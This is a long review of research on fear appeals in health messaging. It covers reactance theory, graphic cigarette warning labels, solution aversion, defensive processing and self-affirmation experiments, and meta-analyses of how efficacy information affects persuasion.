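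*Managing Fear Responses*, an interview study of pictorial warning labels in New Zealand, treats reactance as a way of controlling fear. It divides reactance into complaints that smoking was unfairly singled out ("I reckon alcohol is more dangerous than smokes") and laughter at the labels. Even on this broad definition, fewer of the people interviewed showed reactance than other responses. Abril and colleagues would have counted the laughter as humour, and the remark about alcohol looks more like playing down the danger than defending a freedom. Two teams could therefore report quite different amounts of reactance from the same interviews.

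### Brehm's theory of reactance

*Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a handbook chapter, sets out the two assumptions that the psychologist Jack Brehm made in 1966. The first is that people believe they are free to do certain things. The second is that when something threatens or removes one of these freedoms, they often want to restore it. Reactance is the motivation to restore the freedom, and the theory was not originally about fear.

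For the angry smoker in the table, the process has four steps. He believes he is free to smoke, sees the label as an attempt to stop him, becomes angry and starts to argue with it in his head, and then restores his freedom. He can do this most directly by smoking, or less directly by derogating the source, in this case by deciding that the health department has no business telling him anything. A person doesn't have to want the freedom very much to react this way, so a smoker who hopes to quit next month may still bristle when a label tells him to quit today.

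Brehm thought researchers could not measure reactance directly. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed treating it as a blend of anger and counterarguing, and many later studies have done the same. Dillard and Shen gave people health information worded with more or less respect for their freedom to choose. They measured reactance by combining how angry people felt with the negative thoughts people listed after reading. The less respectful version produced more reactance.

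This definition usefully narrows the meaning of reactance, but a researcher who measures only the blend of anger and counterarguing will find it hard to tell from fear control, because a frightened reader who calls a warning a pack of lies is also counterarguing. Later researchers therefore also ask whether people felt that the message threatened their freedom. That perception is supposed to come before the anger and counterarguing, and reactance theory doesn't explain the hostility without it.

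The theory has also suggested ways to soften a message, such as adding a postscript reminding readers that the decision is theirs. Humour is less dependable. In *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), a test of messages promoting COVID-19 vaccines, humour reduced reactance to the extent that people found it funny but increased reactance in other ways.

### Experiments on graphic cigarette labels

Most of the evidence on whether frightening messages cause reactance comes from gruesome cigarette labels. In *Does exposure to cigarette health warnings elicit psychological reactance in smokers?*, Erceg-Hurn and Steed (2011) showed Australian smokers warnings with or without graphic pictures. Over 80% of those who saw the pictures experienced some reactance, while the text alone provoked little. But the questions covered only feelings such as anger and annoyance, so a smoker annoyed by an ugly photograph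 would have scored the same as one who felt that somebody was trying to control him.

In *Are Graphic Cigarette Warning Labels an Effective Message Strategy?* (2017), LaVoie, Quick and colleagues randomly assigned 435 young adults to a cigarette pack with or without a graphic image. People who saw the image felt a greater threat to their freedom, had more negative thoughts and rated the source as more domineering. In the University of Illinois' *Research shows smokers and nonsmokers alike don't like graphic warnings* (2016), LaVoie identified the source as the government, which participants thought was "too much in their business".

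This is some of the best evidence that a frightening picture can worsen people's opinion of the sender. People were randomly assigned to see different packs, so earlier distrust of the government cannot explain the difference. However, the evidence has two limits. LaVoie told her university that the labels make people angry, but Hall and colleagues, who reviewed the experiment, report that the images increased counterarguing but not anger. "Domineering" is also a narrow criticism, because a person can find the government bossy without thinking that it is lying or has misjudged the danger.

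Hall and colleagues' questionnaire was part of a larger experiment with 1,413 American smokers and non-smokers. Participants were randomly assigned to see one of five warnings with its picture (1,204 people) or only its text (209).

| Average score, 1 to 5 | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| Anger | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Government | 2.54 | 2.88 |
| Exaggeration | 1.81 | 2.05 |
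| Derogation ("pointless", "stupid", "useless") | 2.24 | 2.19 |

The pictures increased the feeling of manipulation by about half a standard deviation and the belief that the warning was exaggerated by about a quarter of one. They made no reliable difference to whether people thought the warning worthless. The more frightening version thus changed people's view of the tactics more than their view of the facts, a difference that a combined score for derogation would have hidden. Every average was below 3, the neutral point, so even with a picture, participants on average disagreed with the complaints.

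The hostility did not cancel the benefit of the pictures either. Participants thought that the pictorial warnings would do more to discourage non-smokers from smoking. Hall and colleagues divided this advantage into a direct effect and an indirect one, which runs through the feeling of manipulation:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of picture on manipulation × link between manipulation and rating)

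0.38 ≈ 0.47 + (0.53 × −0.16)

If feeling manipulated lowered people's ratings, it took 0.09 points off a 0.47-point advantage for the pictures, or just under a fifth. That effect is uncertain because the experiment randomized only the pictures, and people who already thought that warnings don't work may have been quicker to call them manipulative. The ratings were also participants' predictions of how persuasive the warnings would be, and the experimenters did not observe whether anyone smoked less.

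In *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels*, Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016) studied adult smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States. Smokers who reacted more angrily to the labels were more likely to try to quit afterwards. In the countries with pictorial labels, angrier smokers generally paid no less attention to the warnings and thought no less about the risks, although there was a marginal sign of less thought in Canada. Cho and colleagues interpret the anger as a sign of concern. That seems plausible for many of the smokers, since someone worried about his lungs has more reason to be upset by a picture of diseased ones. Because people can complain about a warning and still act on it, hostility is a poor measure of whether the warning failed.

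The non-smokers in the American experiment are hard for both theories to explain. They had no smoking habit to defend, and the labels described a danger they had already avoided. Yet the pictures increased their reactance scores about as much as the smokers' scores, and Hall and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on smoking status. Only 87 smokers saw the text alone, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between smokers and non-smokers. Still, the scales probably record some reactions other than defending freedom or defending against fear. Non-smokers may have thought that a photograph of a diseased body was a crude way to make a point.

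### Where reactance and fear control make different predictions

Reactance depends on a demand that limits someone's choice, while fear control depends on a serious danger without an adequate remedy. A warning that describes such a danger but makes no demand should therefore provoke little reactance and a great deal of fear control. Suppose a town finds a toxic chemical in its tap water and considers four ways to tell the residents, who know nothing about the chemical.

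| Message | Predicted reactance | Predicted fear control |
|---|---|---|
| The water causes liver disease. | Low | High |
| The water causes liver disease. Every household must fit the free filter, which removes the chemical. | High | Low |
| The water causes liver disease. Anyone who wants a free filter, which removes the chemical, can collect one. | Low | Low |
| The water causes liver disease. Every household must fit a filter, although filters remove very little of the chemical. | High | High |

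An experimenter could test fear control against reactance by comparing a town's warning that offers residents no way to protect themselves with an order to fit a working filter. More derogation of the town after the warning would favor fear control, and more after the order would favor reactance. The experimenter would learn almost nothing from comparing an optional working filter with a compulsory useless one, because both theories predict more hostility to the useless one. Graphic cigarette labels don't separate the theories either, because the picture makes the danger more vivid but may also feel like stronger pressure to quit.

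The contrast is less clear in practice, because most people can infer a demand that nobody has stated. "Smoking kills" contains no instruction, but smokers know that the health department wants them to quit. LaVoie's participants felt a greater threat to their freedom when the pack had a picture on it, although a picture of a disease contains no instruction either. A warning is free of demands only if its audience can't easily guess what the sender wants them to do or give up.

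Fear control's prediction is also looser than the table suggests. Frightened residents could leave the town's letter unopened or persuade themselves that their own pipes are clean, and they might then have nothing bad to say about the town. The theory predicts more derogation only on average, and only among residents who took the danger seriously. A researcher who measures derogation alone could miss a strong defensive reaction.

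The content of the insults is another clue to the motive. A resident who mainly resents the pressure is likely to call the officials bossy or interfering. One who is trying to feel less afraid gains more from calling them scaremongers, because if they are, the water may be safe. But "manipulative" fits both motives equally well, and it is one of the most common items on the questionnaires.

Quick, LaVoie and colleagues (2018) tested the two theories together in *Examining Mechanisms Underlying Fear-Control in the Extended Parallel Process Model*. They varied how strongly printed advertisements presented a threat and the efficacy of the response. The advertisements were about hearing loss from noise and "Trepidosis", a virus the researchers had invented, which was a good choice because nobody could already know a remedy for it.

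For both dangers, advertisements with stronger efficacy information made people feel less threat to their freedom. People who felt more of this threat showed more reactance, and those with more reactance were more inclined to minimise the message. In the hearing loss study, more frightened people also felt a greater threat to their freedom. But in both studies, more frightened people had more favourable attitudes to the advice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear mainly drives people to reject a warning.

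The result for efficacy is the most interesting because Brehm's theory does not obviously explain it. Advice to wear earplugs restricts a concertgoer just as much whether or not earplugs work. Perhaps people resent being urged to do something useless or difficult, but feel helped when the same advice looks worthwhile. If so, low efficacy could lead to derogation through resentment as well as fear. The statistical models fitted better with reactance placed before minimisation, but this does not prove that people became angry before they began to dismiss the message.

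Some persuasion researchers would bring the theories closer still by proposing that reactance starts when a message arouses fear and then fails to relieve it. If so, the bare warning about the tap water should provoke plenty of reactance, and the first row of the table would no longer distinguish the theories. The proposal resembles what Janis and Feshbach said about unrelieved tension in 1953. Its drawback is that "reactance" would no longer depend on any threat to freedom beyond the fear itself.

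### When the remedy is unwelcome

Both theories leave out a common reason people reject warnings: they dislike the remedy. Campbell and Kay argue in *Solution Aversion* (2014) that people doubt a problem when they object to the solution that comes with it. Troy Campbell explained in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

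Three of their four studies, some correlational and some experimental, dealt with the environment. They found that Republicans were more sceptical about environmental science partly because their values conflicted with the most commonly discussed solutions, such as more government regulation. The fourth study, on crime, found the same kind of scepticism among people who supported gun control, so the bias is not limited to conservatives.

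Reactance could explain some of this, since a regulation limits what people may do. It fits the crime study less well, because a looser gun law wouldn't take any freedom from a supporter of gun control who dislikes it. She objects to the policy, and doubting the problem makes the policy seem unnecessary.

Solution aversion is mainly a way of denying a danger and need not involve hostility to the person who described it. A resident who hates the idea of a water tax may conclude that the chemical is harmless without thinking less of the chemist who found it. But if the chemist keeps insisting that it is dangerous, the resident may start to wonder who is paying her. An unwelcome remedy also doesn't always make people doubt the danger, since the pregnant woman in Namibia who refused the HIV drug never stopped fearing AIDS.

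A warning that names no solution can still provoke this reaction when the audience already associates one with the problem. Republicans who hear about environmental damage, for example, may think of regulation before anyone mentions it. Because the warning contains no efficacy information, an experimenter might attribute their rejection of it to helplessness when the cause was their dislike of a solution they had thought of themselves.

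Adding a remedy to a warning can therefore make rejection fall, rise or stay the same. Suppose 40% of the town's residents dismiss the warning about the water when it offers no remedy, and the town then proposes a filtration plant paid for by a new tax. Among the half who don't mind the tax, the share who dismiss the warning falls to 25%, because something can now be done about the problem. Among the half who detest the tax, the share rises to 55%. The average is still 40%, so researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that offering a remedy made no difference. To detect the opposite effects, they would have to ask residents what they thought of the tax before telling them about the water.

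## Defensive processing: telling motivated rejection from reasonable doubt

Defensive processing means judging evidence more harshly because its conclusion is unwelcome. The term describes why someone makes a criticism, not whether the criticism is sound. A resident who calls the town's warning about its water exaggerated may be right, since the chemist may have tested only a dozen taps. One resident may complain about the dozen taps because he dreads liver disease, and another may use the same words because she teaches statistics.

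Psychologists have tried to distinguish motivated rejection from reasonable doubt by showing the same evidence to people the conclusion threatens and people it doesn't. If the evidence is weak, both groups should find it weak. If the threatened group judges it more harshly, the quality of the evidence can't explain the difference.

### Coffee drinkers and the caffeine article

In an experiment published in 1987, the psychologist Ziva Kunda had men and women read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Her review *The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes the results. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Among the men, for whom the article was not bad news, heavy and light consumers did not differ.

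Liberman and Chaiken ran a similar experiment in 1992, comparing women who drank coffee with women who didn't. Their article presented fibrocystic disease as a precursor of breast cancer and caffeine as a cause of it. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, report that the coffee drinkers accepted the article less and were more critical of the parts that tied caffeine to cancer. Sherman and his co-authors gave the same article to 60 Stanford students. In their control group, the coffee drinkers rated their acceptance of its conclusions 4.15 on a 9-point scale, against 6.22 for the non-drinkers.

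In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion still feel obliged to justify it in a way that would satisfy a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and give it up if they can't build a plausible case. In *Hot Cognition*, Thagard and Kunda (1987) turned part of this idea into a computer model. The program checks whether a conclusion would help or harm a person's goals, such as staying healthy, then requires less evidence for a welcome conclusion and more for an unwelcome one. For example, a woman who would normally believe that a food causes an illness after hearing of 20 cases might want 40 if she ate that food every day. Thagard and Kunda conceded that they had no direct evidence yet that such stricter standards explained the caffeine result.

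### Questioning a medical test

Coffee drinkers choose to drink coffee, so they may differ from other women in many ways. Peter Ditto and his colleagues avoided this problem by inventing an enzyme deficiency and deciding who would be told they had it. In two experiments, one with Jemmott and Croyle in 1986 and one with Jemmott and Darley in 1988, people took a laboratory test for the deficiency. Those told they had it rated it as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than those told they did not.

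Ditto and Lopez used a similar deception in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how people put a drop of saliva on a test strip, supposedly to detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and waited. People with an unfavourable result questioned the test more than people with a favourable one. Ditto and Lopez took this to mean that people require more evidence for a conclusion they dislike, and so keep wondering whether the strip was faulty when they would have stopped looking after good news.

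### The objection from prior beliefs

People who start with different beliefs can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If a pharmacy machine shows a temperature of 31°C for a woman who feels well, she will rightly blame the machine, though she would not have questioned a reading of 37°C.

Suppose 1 person in 100 has an enzyme deficiency, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If 1,000 people take the test, the results are as follows.

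| | Has the deficiency | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test is unfavourable | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Test is favourable | 1 | 891 | 892 |

Only 9 of the 108 people with an unfavourable result, or about 8%, have the deficiency. Of the 892 with a favourable result, 891 are healthy. Even a statistician with no emotional stake in the result would question the unfavourable one much more, as the people in Ditto's experiments did. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because although the two groups start with similar beliefs, one then receives news that fits those beliefs and the other receives news that conflicts with them. Kunda makes the same objection, noting that students tend to assume they are healthier than average, so they may infer that a test showing otherwise is invalid or that a deficiency they have can't be serious.

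The objection is stronger still where people have chosen the behaviour in question. In a 1965 study, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, but they may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe the idea that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinise information as widely accepted by then. It requires no fear and no threat to anyone. (A smoker's prior belief may itself be the product of years of wishful thinking, but that would not make his reading of this particular report defensive.)

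### Attempts to rule out prior beliefs

Kunda designed her 1987 experiment partly to meet this objection. If heavy coffee drinkers doubted the article because they already thought caffeine harmless, men who drank a lot of coffee should have doubted it too, but they didn't. This is a good argument, but it assumes that men and women held the same beliefs about caffeine. A woman who has drunk six cups a day for years without any breast trouble also has a little evidence of her own, which a man lacks.

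In 1989 Kunda and B. R. Sherman went further and reversed the conclusion for some readers. Some people read a detailed account of a study in which caffeine made a serious disease worse, and others read that caffeine held the disease back. Heavy caffeine consumers were less persuaded by the first version, and light consumers were less persuaded by the second. Readers threatened by the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound, including the prestige of the research institution. They still rated the strong parts of the study above the weak parts, but gave the strong parts less credit than other readers did.

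Reversing the conclusion shows that neither group was simply more critical. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because heavy consumers may always have thought caffeine was good for them and light consumers may always have thought it was bad.

An experiment by Morris and Swann is harder to explain by prior beliefs alone. They showed students a video in which young people with AIDS made emotional appeals. Compared with students who saw no video, virgins who watched it thought themselves at greater risk of HIV, and students who had had sex thought themselves at less risk. A sceptic who finds a warning weak has a reason to keep her old opinion, but usually not to change it in the opposite direction. A student who had imagined that people like her caught HIV might feel safer, though, if everyone in the video had lived very differently.

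### Self-affirmation

The best reply to the objection is an experiment that changes how threatening a conclusion is without changing the evidence or people's earlier beliefs. Self-affirmation is meant to do this. According to the theory Claude Steele developed in the 1980s, people want to see themselves as moral, sensible and capable. A coffee drinker who reads an article on the dangers of coffee may feel that she has been foolish, and she can protect her self-image by rejecting the article. If something else reminds her that she is a worthwhile person, she should find it easier to admit that drinking coffee was a mistake.

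In the first study by Sherman and colleagues, 28 of the 60 women drank coffee and 32 did not. Each woman ranked five kinds of value (social, political, religious, theoretical and aesthetic) by their importance to her and then read the caffeine article. Next, half the women, chosen at random, filled in a questionnaire about the value they had ranked highest (the affirmation), and the others filled in one about the value they had ranked lowest. All the women then rated how far they agreed that caffeine was linked to the disease and how important it was for women to cut down. The table gives the average of the two ratings.

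| | Coffee drinkers | Non-drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on least important value | 4.15 | 6.22 |
| Questionnaire on most important value | 7.23 | 5.81 |

Coffee drinkers who were affirmed, by answering a questionnaire about a value they cared about, accepted the article far more than the other coffee drinkers and had stronger intentions to cut down on caffeine (6.10 against 2.73). Prior beliefs can't easily explain this, because the coffee drinkers were randomly assigned to that questionnaire. The affirmation didn't merely make women agreeable, since it made no reliable difference to the non-drinkers. It also didn't improve the women's mood, although affirmed women felt better about themselves.

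The reversal in the table is odd. If affirmation only removed a bias, the coffee drinkers should have risen to about the same level as the non-drinkers, but they ended up 1.4 points above them. Sherman and colleagues had predicted a reversal, and coffee drinkers do have more reason to take an interest in the subject, but that doesn't make caffeine any more likely to cause a disease. Perhaps affirmation made the coffee drinkers too ready to believe. After the experiment, the researchers told everyone that real studies of caffeine and breast cancer were inconclusive and contradictory. By that standard, the "defensive" women at 4.15 were closer to the truth than the affirmed women at 7.23.

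Counting the women's criticisms would not have shown who was being defensive. The women listed the thoughts they had had while reading, and two coders who did not know each woman's group sorted these into favourable thoughts and unfavourable ones, such as "The study was poor, it had no control group." The balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts was about the same in all four groups.

Sherman and colleagues suggest that affirmation changed the influence of women's thoughts about the article on how much they accepted it. Among affirmed women, those with more favourable thoughts also accepted the article more (a correlation of 0.46), while among unaffirmed women there was almost no relationship (0.09). The unaffirmed women may have decided against the article regardless of what they thought of its arguments. But with about 30 women in each group, two correlations could easily differ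 this much by chance.

A second study showed an AIDS education video to 61 Stanford students, all of whom had had sex, and measured their behaviour. Beforehand, half of them (the affirmed group) spent five minutes writing about their most important value, while the rest wrote about why a value they had ranked ninth might matter to the average student. In the 12-minute film, six people with AIDS talked about how they had caught it. Afterwards, affirmed students rated their own risk of HIV at 4.02 on a 9-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the others. When the experimenter offered condoms at 10 cents each, 50% of the affirmed students bought some, compared with 25% of the others, and 78% took a leaflet, compared with 54%. Both differences in behaviour were only just statistically significant.

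The affirmation led the women, but not the men, to see their own risk as more like that of the people in the film. The film featured four heterosexual women and two gay men, so most of the men in the study had a fair reason to think it did not describe them. Affirmation would not be expected to remove a reasonable doubt, and it apparently did not remove theirs.

Other experiments have found an effect in the same direction. Reed and Aspinwall reported in 1998 that affirmation reduced biased processing of information about a health risk. *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009), an experiment with 84 coffee drinkers and non-drinkers, takes the basic effect as established and looks for it at the "implicit level", in responses that people do not deliberately report. These experiments vary the design rather than repeat it exactly, and they are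 better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

The first caffeine result is too large to be credible as a general estimate. If the affirmed and unaffirmed coffee drinkers were equally numerous, about 14 in each group, the gap between them was roughly 2.2 standard deviations, which is comparable to the difference in height between men and women. A questionnaire with ten pairs of statements about values is unlikely to shift people's opinions of medical research that much. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, and a health campaign that relied on affirmation would probably have a much weaker effect.

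Even if the effect is real, it shows only that the rejection was motivated, not that fear was the motive. On Steele's theory, the coffee drinkers were protecting their image of themselves as sensible people. The two motives often occur together in health research, because most of the dangers come from things people choose to do. But when somebody else causes the danger, people can feel fear without a threat to their self-image. For example, a resident whose water a factory has poisoned may be terrified, but he has no reason to feel foolish for having drunk it.

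### Whether a remedy makes people less defensive

These studies found defensiveness in people who could act on the warning. The women in the caffeine studies could drink less coffee, and the students who watched the AIDS film could use condoms. Evidently, people can reject a warning defensively even when they have an effective response, if accepting the warning would be unpleasant for some other reason. To link defensiveness to low efficacy, an experimenter has to vary how effective the remedy is.

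Among the enzyme studies, Ditto, Jemmott and Darley's 1988 experiment comes closest to testing fear control, because it varied what people heard about treatment. The theory predicts that people who think they have an untreatable deficiency will disparage the test more than people who think theirs is treatable. But Kunda's summary compares only people with and without the supposed deficiency, so it doesn't show whether treatability affected their reactions.

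In *Fear Appeals Motivate Acceptance of Action Recommendations*, Das, de Wit and Stroebe (2003) propose that threatened people are biased in two directions. They look for faults in the description of the danger because they don't want it to be true. If the evidence is too good to dismiss, they then look for merits in the remedy because they want it to work. For example, a woman might quibble with the statistics on breast cancer but accept weak arguments for screening.

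Researchers tested this in three experiments with Dutch students. Everyone read about illnesses caused by stress, either mild ones such as cold hands and feet or serious ones such as heart disease, and then read weak or strong arguments for a stress management course. In the first two experiments, students who considered themselves vulnerable to stress liked the course better than other students did and were more inclined to take it. In the second, which had 111 participants, 50% of the students who considered themselves vulnerable signed up for five two-hour sessions, compared with 10% of the others.

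The quality of the arguments made less difference to the vulnerable students. In the second experiment, those who felt safe rated the course at about 4.0 on a 7-point scale after weak arguments and 4.6 after strong ones. Those who felt vulnerable rated it at about 5.0 and 5.2. Das and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two groups' responses to argument quality was not significant.

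Students who worry about stress may like stress courses for reasons unrelated to bias. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore gave 118 students a bogus personality test and told them at random that their risk was high or low. Those at "high risk" intended more strongly to take the course (4.69 against 3.88). They also rated the consequences of stress as less severe (5.08 against 5.70), so they were playing down the danger while favouring the remedy. Das and colleagues write that vulnerability improved attitudes to the course in every experiment, but in this one it had no significant overall effect on those attitudes. The bogus test also had a fairly weak effect, since even the high-risk group rated its own vulnerability at only 3.70, below the midpoint of the scale. *The processing of fear-arousing communications* reports two further experiments that found the same two biases,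 against the threat and in favour of the remedy.

These findings challenge Witte's model, in which efficacy matters most to people who take the danger seriously. Das and colleagues suggest that people who feel vulnerable talk themselves into believing in a remedy, so its real effectiveness matters less to them than to calmer people. A frightened patient who pays for a useless cure fits their account better than Witte's. But their experiments did not vary efficacy. Even the weak arguments favoured the course, and no student read that it failed or was too hard to complete. Someone offered no remedy can't be biased in favour of one, and playing down the danger may be her only way to feel better. The experiments are therefore compatible with more derogation when a warning offers no remedy, but they provide no direct evidence of it.

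People do not always favour the remedy. In *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing*, a set of experiments that included warnings about caffeine, people to whom a warning applied saw the danger as less severe, the recommended change as less effective and themselves as less able to make it. They became less defensive when they thought further about the consequences of caffeine. The Dutch results may differ because a stress course adds something to a student's life, while giving up coffee takes away a daily pleasure, and people who don't want to try can conveniently believe that they would fail.

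Low perceived efficacy may be a result of defensiveness as well as a cause. Roberto and colleagues found that students who doubted the value of social distancing were more likely to call news about Covid exaggerated. Some of them may have dismissed the news because they felt helpless, but others may have dismissed both the news and the advice because they wanted to go to parties.

### When a criticism counts as defensive

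Suppose a resident reads the town's warning about liver disease and tells the chemist that samples from a dozen taps are too few to prove anything. Anyone who wants to call this defensive first has to check whether the resident is right. If an expert who lives elsewhere would make the same objection, the remark is not evidence of a motive. The resident may still have one, but the sample would still be too small.

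Even if his objection is weaker than he thinks, it may come from his prior beliefs rather than defensiveness. If he paid for his own test last year and it found nothing, he has grounds to suspect the chemist's result. A double standard is a better sign of defensiveness. If he was satisfied last year when the town declared the water safe after testing ten taps, he can't consistently object that the chemist tested only twelve. That comparison is fair, though, only if he had no other reason to expect clean water.

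He can also be compared with any neighbours whose water comes from private wells that the chemical can't reach. If they know as much as he does about the town and its chemist, and find the report convincing, his objection seems to depend on having something to lose. The most telling test is to reduce the threat without changing the report. If he learns that his own street has a separate supply and promptly loses interest in how many taps the chemist tested, that number probably wasn't his reason for rejecting the report.

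A remark that passes all these tests is defensive, but it isn't necessarily fear control. The resident could be protecting the price of his house or his pride in having voted for the mayor who runs the waterworks. For the remark to be fear control, he must have been afraid before he made it, and disparaging the report must have served to reduce his fear. Someone who has only his comment in the local newspaper can judge whether the objection is sound and perhaps spot a double standard, but can't tell whether he was afraid or why he objected. Experiments don't remove this difficulty, because they compare averages. The difference between the two groups of coffee drinkers suggests that some of them were defensive, but doesn't show which ones.

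## Whether low efficacy increases derogation: the pooled evidence

A warning without a remedy could fail in two ways. It could persuade fewer people to protect themselves, or it could lead more people to attack the warning and whoever sent it. Witte's model predicts both, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Suppose a town writes to 100 residents that their water could cause liver disease but offers no way to make it safe. Without the letter, 20 of them would drink bottled water and 5 would call the town's officials scaremongers. With it, 30 drink bottled water and 25 call the officials scaremongers. Researchers could conclude that the letter worked or that it backfired, depending on which outcome they measured.

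Most of the hundreds of experiments on fear appeals measured whether the warning persuaded people. Meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, are therefore much more informative about persuasion than about hostility toward the message or messenger.

### Persuasion with and without a remedy

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. Each sample compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a milder message or none. The outcome was some mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Overall, the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), so a typical person who received the fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

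The effect was larger when the message included an efficacy statement, which assured people that the advice would work, that they could follow it, or both. The average d was 0.43 with such a statement (92 samples, 95% CI 0.31 to 0.55) and 0.21 without one (154 samples, 95% CI 0.13 to 0.29). The confidence intervals don't overlap.

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that these figures support the weak version of the theory, in which a fear appeal without an efficacy statement only works less well. In the strong version, such an appeal backfires, leaving people less persuaded than a milder message would. They also examined many other features of the messages, the advice and the audiences, and found none that made fear appeals backfire.

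This is good evidence that a warning without a stated remedy usually persuades people a little. It is weaker evidence that the missing remedy caused the smaller effect, because it comes from comparing different studies. Experimenters who included an efficacy statement may also have written better messages or chosen easier advice. Many people who read a message that names no remedy will also already know of one.

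Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, addressed part of this problem by separating messages that left out the remedy from messages that disparaged it. They also separated response efficacy (whether the advice works) from self-efficacy (whether people can follow it). Their 158 comparisons, with 19,736 participants, covered intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. The averages below are adjusted for message topic.

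| What the fear appeal told people | Comparisons | Average d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response works | 81 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| The response works poorly | 17 | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| You can do it | 44 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 104 | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |

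Only the assurance that the response works made a reliable difference. Even the discouraging messages had positive average effects, although the effect of messages that called the advice hard to follow could easily be zero.

Bigsby and Albarracín suggest two reasons why a fear appeal that disparages its own remedy might still persuade people to use it. Experimenters may have made the frightening message more persuasive than its milder counterpart in other ways, or any mention of efficacy may prompt people to think about what they could do. The discouragement was also sometimes mild. One message that they counted as negative told readers, "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV". That is true, and much milder than telling people that nothing will help. Discouraging messages are rare. Citing Popova's 2012 review, Bigsby and Albarracín say this is likely because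 researchers consider it unethical to try to lower people's confidence in protecting themselves.

The result for self-efficacy contradicts both Rogers's theory and Witte's, but it depends on very few direct tests. Of the 84 manuscripts in the meta-analysis, only one varied self-efficacy information independently of response efficacy information. Encouraging messages such as "It'll be easy, don't worry", used in one experiment, may also have failed to convince readers.

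People's beliefs about efficacy may matter more than what the message tells them. Bigsby and Albarracín list the results of a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which selected interventions according to whether they had raised people's perceived efficacy. The average effect was 0.38 for interventions that raised only perceived response efficacy and 0.98 for those that also raised perceived self-efficacy. Each average comes from only seven or eight comparisons, and not all of them involved fear appeals, but the gap is a reason not to dismiss self-efficacy yet.

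### Why the meta-analyses disagree about backfiring

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion about fear appeals. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour, and found six. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They advise against using threatening messages unless a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

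"Only" here cannot mean that the other two effects were both zero. Let T be the effect of raising threat and E the effect of raising efficacy. A campaigner who starts with a mild message and a poor remedy can reach a threatening message with a good remedy in two ways: improve the remedy and then raise the threat, or raise the threat and then improve the remedy. Both routes must produce the same total change:

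E(low threat) + T(high efficacy) = T(low efficacy) + E(high threat)

E(low threat) + 0.31 = T(low efficacy) + 0.71

So E(low threat) must exceed T(low efficacy) by 0.40. If improving the remedy does nothing when the threat is low, then raising the threat when the remedy is poor has an effect of −0.40, a substantial backfire. If raising the threat does nothing when the remedy is poor, then improving the remedy has an effect of 0.40 even when the threat is low, contrary to the theory. This arithmetic is approximate because a meta-analysis estimates each effect separately. Six studies are too few to show which case is closer to the truth, so a backfire remains possible even though Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find one.

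The meta-analyses also compared different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether frightening messages worked better than milder ones, separately for studies whose messages included a remedy and studies whose messages did not. Peters and colleagues compared people within the same experiment who had read different combinations of threat and efficacy. This design is a better test of the theory, but it left them with six studies instead of 248. They also measured behavior, which is harder to change than intention, because a student can intend to floss while in the laboratory and never do it.

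When Bigsby and Albarracín looked only at experiments that varied efficacy within a frightening message, people who read about an effective response were 0.79 standard deviations more persuaded than people who read nothing about efficacy or something discouraging. This estimate comes from 19 comparisons with 2,166 participants and is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found. The gap was only 0.17 in Bigsby and Albarracín's main analysis, which compared messages with and without response efficacy across different studies. Offering a remedy seems to make a frightening message much more persuasive, but even the larger figure doesn't show that people who were frightened and offered no remedy were less persuaded than if they hadn't been frightened.

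*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes how Kok and colleagues, including Peters and Ruiter, revived the disagreement in 2018 by arguing that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. It lists seven published comments on their article. Opponents of fear appeals object that they trigger defensive reactions, while supporters cite their effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Both could be right, because a campaign can persuade most of its audience a little and make the rest defensive.

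### Stronger fear and reminders of death

Janis's inverted U also implies that some warnings are too frightening to work. Most meta-analyses tested it with studies that had only two levels of fear, and a message that one researcher calls moderate may be one that another calls mild. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore used the 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels, and compared the most frightening message with the one in the middle. On average, the two were about equally persuasive (d = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

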